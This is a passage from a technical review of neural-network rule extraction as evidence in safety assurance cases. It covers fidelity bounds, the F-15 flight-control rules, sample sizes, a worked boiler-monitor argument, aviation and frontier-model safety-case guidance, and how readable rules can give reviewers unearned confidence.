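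*Bern2Edge* takes a less exact approach. It first trains a smaller network with Bernstein-polynomial activation functions to imitate the original, then derives rules from those functions. On the gamma-ray task MAGIC, its 44 rules reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for ECLAIRE's 396 rules.

On the task of predicting income from census data, between 4% and 22% of test inputs matched none of Bern2Edge's rules, depending on the network and settings. A small decision tree classifies these inputs, and in one test it was right for only 72% of them. A safety argument would have to address this tree as well as the rules.

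The rules made proofs easier. On MAGIC, the researchers took test cases that the rules classified correctly and allowed each input to vary by up to 5% of its standard deviation. They could prove that the output stayed the same for 42.7% of these cases with the rules and 16.0% with the Bernstein network. The network may be stable in more cases than they could prove, because the method for calculating its bounds is less precise.

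### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an extracted rule set matches the network on every input, the developer can deploy the rules instead of the network. Otherwise, the rules describe the network incorrectly on some inputs, and a reader can't tell which ones.

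In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson write that most people never try to build an interpretable model. They doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. The experiments by Benamira and colleagues support this view for tabular data. On the census task, their more accurate version reached 85.1% accuracy with 288 rules, while a method that learns rules directly from the data reached 85.2% with 16. But the direct method could not handle the large genetic datasets.

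High fidelity does not guarantee that an extracted tree can replace a network used as a controller. A tree that differs from the network in a single state can earn no reward, so the developer has to test the tree in operation before replacing the network.

One reply to Rudin is that a developer may need a network to find good rules. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER on cart-pole with an older method that trains a tree directly, with no network to imitate. After 200,000 runs, the older method earned 104.3 points, while VIPER's tree earned the maximum of 200. A trained network can label any number of new states and estimate how much a wrong action in each would lower the score, which recorded data alone can't do.

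This is a reason to train a network but not to deploy it, so it is compatible with Rudin's advice. The need for a teacher may also be shrinking. The cart-pole trees that König and colleagues set out to improve were trained without one and already scored 496 out of 500 points.

Rudin's advice is harder to follow where no known rule set performs well enough. The Walker2d tree lost more than half of the reward, and NeSyFOLD's rules for ten types of room were far less accurate than the network. In such cases, a developer who insists on readable rules must accept a much worse system.

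Rules that are too inaccurate to deploy can still help reviewers find faults in the network. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions, and judge it by its errors on those questions. By that standard, even the failed extraction from Weiss and colleagues' e-mail network was useful, because it exposed real errors. But Rudin's objection still applies fully when the rules look harmless, because they may leave out the fault.

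## Extracted rules as evidence in an assurance case

If a developer keeps the network in service, its extracted rules can serve only as evidence about it. In the early 2000s, researchers working for NASA tried to use extracted rules this way for a network that helped fly a fighter aircraft. They were looking for new kinds of evidence because training and testing alone could not reliably certify a network for safety-critical use, as Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) argued in *Verification and validation of neural networks*. Taylor (2005) wrote in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* that no standard for verifying neural networks existed at the time.

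### The F-15 flight-control study

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control project put two kinds of network into a modified F-15. One was fixed and gave a baseline estimate of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The other kept learning in flight so that it could adjust to problems such as a jammed control surface. In the 2004 paper *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias extracted rules from the second kind.

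A dynamic cell structure network stores a list of points, or centres, and assigns each input to the nearest one. The inputs nearest to the same centre form a cell. The network learns by moving its centres and adding new ones. The extraction algorithm writes one rule for each cell:

1. Train the network and record which cell each training input falls into.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest value of every input variable.
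3. Join these ranges with "and" to form the rule's condition.
4. Use the cell's class as the conclusion, or a range for each output if the outputs are numbers.

One rule for the F-15 covers Mach numbers from 0.739 to 0.774, altitudes from 20,271 to 21,234, and narrow ranges for two airflow angles. It gives a range of 0.346 to 0.409 for a coefficient of the aircraft's pitching.

Darrah and colleagues compared the ranges in the rules with the input ranges in the project's requirements documents. For example, neither Mach number nor altitude should reach zero, so a rule whose range includes zero should be investigated. One possible cause is that the network started with its first centres at zero. Darrah and colleagues describe such violations as possibilities and report none from the flight networks.

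The comparison covers only the recorded inputs, because the ranges come from them. The network assigns every input to its nearest centre, however far away that is, so a rule with a correct altitude range does not show what the network outputs at other altitudes. If no recorded input is nearest to a centre at zero, the algorithm has no data for that cell and there is no range to check.

The boxes can also cover inputs that belong to another cell. For example, if a network has two inputs and centres at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), an input belongs to the first cell when x1 + x2 < 1. Suppose the training inputs in this cell are (0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9). Its box then runs from 0.05 to 0.9 in both directions and includes (0.8, 0.8), which belongs to the second cell and is close to its centre.

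Elsewhere, the boxes leave gaps. One of the printed flight rules covers an airflow angle from 1.2545 to 1.8311 and another covers the same angle from 1.8323 to 2.1414, so neither applies at 1.832.

Oblique rules could describe the cells exactly. An input x is nearer to centre a than to centre b if:

2(b − a) · x < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

In the example, this gives x1 + x2 < 1. Each cell needs one such condition for every neighbouring cell. A later geometric method reached 100% agreement with a trained network of this type, but Darrah and colleagues warned that an exact description of the cells might be no easier to understand than the network's own weights.

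The researchers measured fidelity only on the Iris data, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species, where the rules and the network agreed on 82% of the test flowers. They gave no fidelity figure for the flight networks, which they had trained on simulator data, and were still looking for a way to measure it. An assessor therefore could not tell how often the flight rules disagreed with the networks.

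The network kept learning in flight, so the rules described it only at the moment of extraction, and even a perfect figure would soon have been out of date. Darrah and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction to follow the changes, but an assessor has to approve the network before those changes happen.

### From fidelity to a limit on unsafe behaviour

Suppose that the network is fixed and that an assessor has checked the rules against a safety requirement. Whenever the network breaks the requirement, one of two things must be true. Either the rules give the same output, in which case they break the requirement too, or the rules and the network disagree. Therefore:

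P(network violates) ≤ P(rules violate) + P(rules and network disagree)

The last term is one minus the fidelity. If the rules never break the requirement and their fidelity is 95%, the network may still break it on up to 5% of inputs. For rules with 82% fidelity, as on the Iris data, the limit is 18%.

The true rate may be far lower, since many disagreements are harmless. But fidelity alone can't rule out the worst case, in which the network is unsafe on exactly the inputs where it departs from the rules. This could happen in practice, because extraction methods search for simple patterns, and a fault in a well-trained network is often an exception to one.

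When outputs are numbers, the assessor first has to define agreement between the network and the rules. For the flight rules, agreement could mean that the network's output lies inside the range the rule gives. The rules would then count as violating the requirement whenever that range includes an unsafe value.

The limit gets much weaker for controllers, which make many decisions in a row. A single disagreement can take the system into a state that the rules would have avoided, so the last term has to cover every decision in a run. In the drone study, the extracted trees had a fidelity of 97.9% and a collision probability of 0.3%, against a permitted 1%. For the original networks, the limit is 0.3% + 2.1% = 2.4% after one decision, which already exceeds the permitted 1%. After 48 decisions it passes 100%, so it no longer constrains the collision probability.

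### How many comparisons a fidelity claim needs

An assessor can only estimate the disagreement rate from a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the assessor needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A single disagreement raises the number required by more than half:

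| Disagreement rate to rule out | Comparisons if none disagree | Comparisons if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The assessor has to fix the number of comparisons and the number of permitted disagreements in advance, because extending the test after every disagreement will eventually pass rules that should have failed. If the developer corrects the rules after a disagreement, the test has to start again with fresh inputs.

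A computer can easily make three million comparisons, but the inputs have to be independent. If only one camera image every ten seconds counts as independent, recording three million of them takes almost a year.

For readable rules, however, the main problem is usually how often they disagree with the network, rather than the number of comparisons. Rules with 95% fidelity would disagree with the network about 150 times in 3,000 comparisons. Even the pixel rules for cracks in buildings, with 99.3% fidelity, would disagree about 21 times. Making more comparisons would give more precise estimates of these rates but would not lower them.

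If a program can check whether each output meets the requirement, it is simpler for the assessor to skip the rules and count the network's violations on the same number of inputs. Fidelity is useful when checking an output takes a lot of work, because comparing the rules with the network doesn't require the correct answers.

### Changed and hostile inputs

All the probabilities in the bound must refer to the same distribution of inputs. If the disagreement rate is 0.1% under the tested conditions, but 2% of the inputs in operation come from untested conditions, the rules and the network could disagree on all of that 2%. The limit on disagreement then rises to about 2.1%. If the system moves to an entirely new environment, the old measurement provides no limit.

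Such changes are common. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that an autonomous system's environment can shift over time and produce conditions nobody considered during design. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) calls changes in the operational profile a major challenge for every safety argument that relies on field testing.

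An attacker who chooses the inputs creates a more extreme change. If the rules have 99.9% fidelity, the network may behave differently from them on one input in 1,000, and the attacker needs only one such input that is also unsafe. That input may be extremely rare in normal operation, so random comparisons are unlikely to find it before the attacker does.

Dong and colleagues try to account for small changes to the inputs by combining the operational profile with evidence of robustness. They estimate the proportion of small variations around an input that the network misclassifies, because they consider it unrealistic to demand that none are. This estimate is useful when variations arise by chance, such as from sensor noise, but it is of little use against an attacker who can search for the misclassified ones.

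A proved rule doesn't have this weakness, although the region it covers may be small.

### An assurance argument for a boiler monitor

An assurance argument can combine proof, measured fidelity and expert review. For example, a network might read a boiler's sensors and decide whether to raise an alarm. The top claim would be that, in normal operation of this type of boiler, fewer than one state in 10,000 is dangerous and triggers no alarm.

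Deciding whether a state is dangerous takes an hour of physical simulation. Testing the claim directly would require simulating about 30,000 recorded states, which would take one computer almost three and a half years. The developer instead extracts a decision tree from the network. The tree has 98% fidelity on the recorded states, so even if the tree is perfectly safe, the bound is 2%, which is 200 times the permitted rate.

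The disagreements are more useful than this percentage. The tree and the network disagree on about 600 of the 30,000 states. Suppose that in 540 of these, only the network raises an alarm, which is at worst a false alarm. In the other 60, only the tree does. The developer simulates these 60 states, which takes two and a half days.

If any of the 60 states is dangerous, the developer has found a fault in the network. If none is, the only states left to check are those in which neither the tree nor the network raises an alarm. Engineers have reviewed every "no alarm" leaf of the tree and concluded that none contains a dangerous state. If they are right, the network missed no dangerous state in the sample, which supports the top claim with 95% confidence.

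The tree has therefore replaced 30,000 simulations with 60 simulations and a review. The complete argument has three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network raises an alarm whenever temperature > 80 and pressure ≤ 3 | A solver's proof | Whether these limits are right and the sensors accurate |
| The tree is never silent in a dangerous state | The engineers' review of the "no alarm" leaves | Errors that the engineers missed |
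| The network is almost never silent in a dangerous state where the tree raises an alarm | The comparison on 30,000 states and the 60 simulations | Conditions missing from the recordings |

The other two sub-claims already support the top claim, but the developer needs the proof of the first to exclude rare, destructive failures. Suppose that high temperature with low pressure is the most destructive combination and occurs in one state in 100,000. The recordings then have a 74% chance of containing no example of it, and a network that always failed there would still satisfy the top claim.

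The argument also assumes that the developer doesn't retrain the network and that the 30,000 states are independent. A boiler changes slowly, so the developer might record one state per hour from each boiler. With 20 boilers, collecting the states takes about two months.

The engineers' review is the weakest part. If they wrongly accept a "no alarm" leaf and the network also raises no alarm there, the comparison shows no disagreement, so nobody simulates those states. Zhao and colleagues recommend quantifying this kind of doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the engineers missed an error and a 5% chance that the sample was misleading, the total doubt can reach 15%. Recording more states would reduce only the 5%. Simulating a random sample of the states in which neither the tree nor the network raises an alarm would test the review.

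### Guidance from York and EASA

Published guidance allows such an argument but doesn't require one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a process for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment.

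Extracted rules fit best into the verification stage, where AMLAS combines tests with formal verification. A developer who uses formal verification has to support three claims:

- The formal properties capture the intent of the safety requirement.
- The proof shows that these properties hold.
- The formal model is close enough to the learned model and its environment.

For a rule proved directly on the network, the last claim is mostly about rounding errors and the environment. If the developer has verified an extracted tree instead, the claim also depends on the tree's fidelity to the network, so the argument has a gap unless it includes a fidelity figure.

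For AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden road sign in fog. Such data are good for finding faults, but fidelity measured on them doesn't describe normal operation and can't be used in the bound without reweighting. The developer therefore needs one sample for finding disagreements between the rules and the network, and another for measuring how common they are.

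Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability among the wider factors that influence a model's design, along with performance and reusability. The developer has to show that choices made for these reasons don't compromise the safety requirements.

Aviation guidance deals with explanations in more detail. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. It separates the needs of pilots and other end users from those of engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators.

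For the second group, the developer should identify who needs explanations and why, then document methods that meet those needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. An extracted rule set describes the whole model, so it would be what EASA calls an item-level explanation. EASA's examples come from image networks and include pictures of filters and of the inputs that activate a unit most strongly.

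Explanations don't replace other evidence in this framework. EASA treats learning assurance, the systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the data and training, as a prerequisite for explainability. Under EASA's guidance, the system should also monitor whether the range and distribution of its inputs stay within its design limits. A boiler monitor that does this could warn its operators when the fidelity figure no longer applies.

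Under Issue 02, EASA would at first accept no learned components at the highest levels of criticality, which for aircraft are levels A and B. A civil version of the F-15 network would probably fall into one of these levels and so be excluded, however good its extracted rules were.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It then released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. The inclusion of symbolic AI could matter to developers who deploy extracted rules in place of a network.

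According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if people independently verify everything it produces. If they rely on its output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this reasoning, a rule extraction program needs little scrutiny if a solver then proves its rules, but much more if the rules go straight to a reviewer, because an error in the program could hide an error in the network.

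ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in vehicles, and UL 4600, on autonomous products, play a similar role for road vehicles. Both call for a structured safety argument from the developer, so extracted rules could serve as evidence for a particular claim.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to adopt safety cases too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies a definition from older safety-critical industries that requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Readable rules can make a case easier to understand, but its conclusions about the network are valid only if they are supported by the rules' fidelity to the network or by proof.

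*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into families, including empirical, mechanistic, expert-driven and formal evidence. Rule extraction can produce evidence in several of these families. A fidelity measurement is empirical, a proved rule is formal, and a reviewer's opinion of the rules is expert-driven. Rules that refer to internal features could count as mechanistic evidence, provided someone has tested what those features respond to. A safety case should list these items separately, because a strong result for one doesn't strengthen the others.

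For frontier models, most of this evidence doesn't exist yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a 2024 suggestion by Marie Buhl and colleagues that safety cases could rely on evaluations in the short term and on mathematical models and proofs later. The evaluations are meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an argument of this type about cyberattacks.

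Extracted rules are poorly suited to showing that a model can't do something, though they are better at showing what it does. The rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small run to millions and still leave out much of the model. If a partial list has no rule that describes how to attack a computer, the extraction may have missed one.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) are concerned that a good safety case is now weaker evidence that its writers understood the system. Developers work under time pressure, and AI can write documents that seem coherent. They therefore want the decision-maker's understanding to be assessed as well as the safety case.

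Their method requires the developer to list any simplifications that are false but useful, and to show that each is true enough for the decision. They call these felicitous falsehoods, a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. An extracted rule set with less than 100% fidelity is one such simplification. Rules with 95% fidelity may be true enough for choosing which sensor to test first, but not for claiming that the network fails less than once in 10,000 states.

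The decision-maker also writes a statement that covers what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. Tests of their ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise support this statement. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method and designed tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish understanding from familiarity with the documents.

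### Unearned confidence from readable rules

Darrah and colleagues concluded that extracted rules would at least provide "some sense of confidence that the network will behave as it was intended". Critics of rule extraction object that a short, sensible rule set may give a reviewer that confidence even if it omits the network's faults.

Extraction methods make this likely because they favour short rules, and the shortest rules often describe the intended behaviour. Suppose a network follows a simple rule except for a fault that affects one input in 1,000. Describing the fault would raise fidelity by only 0.1 percentage points, so a method that penalises length will usually leave it out. The rules then match the specification better than the network does, as happened with the grammar extracted from the transformer for balanced parentheses.

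Asking reviewers whether an explanation seems right can make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues propose to measure interpretability as the share of inputs, weighted by the operational profile, on which the explanation is consistent with a human's. Suppose a network recognises wolves by the snow in the background. A human would point to features such as ears and teeth, so a false explanation that mentions them would score higher than a faithful one that mentions the snow. The measure could help find inputs on which the network reasons unexpectedly, but a high score is not evidence of fidelity.

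How much confidence a clean review deserves depends on how often reviewers would find a fault if there were one. Suppose that one network in five has a serious fault, that the extracted rules include it half the time, and that reviewers notice it in 80% of those cases. They then find 40% of the faults. If they find nothing, the probability of a fault falls only from 20% to 13%:

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.13

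If the rules include the fault just one time in ten, the probability falls only slightly, to a little under 19%. The rules may be equally easy to read in both cases, so reviewers can't tell from their impression of them which case applies.

The VisionLogic experiment is the closest available evidence on human reviewers. It measured people's predictions rather than their confidence, so it can't show whether they became overconfident. But the explanations did not help people predict which foxes the network would confuse. This suggests that explanations can fail to reveal the kind of error an assessor is looking for.

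A developer can measure the detection rate by training several networks with known faults, extracting rules from each, and giving the rules to reviewers who don't know which networks are faulty. If the reviewers find 8 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. Including some sound networks would show how often the reviewers raise false alarms. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first, so the detection rate for real faults may well be lower.
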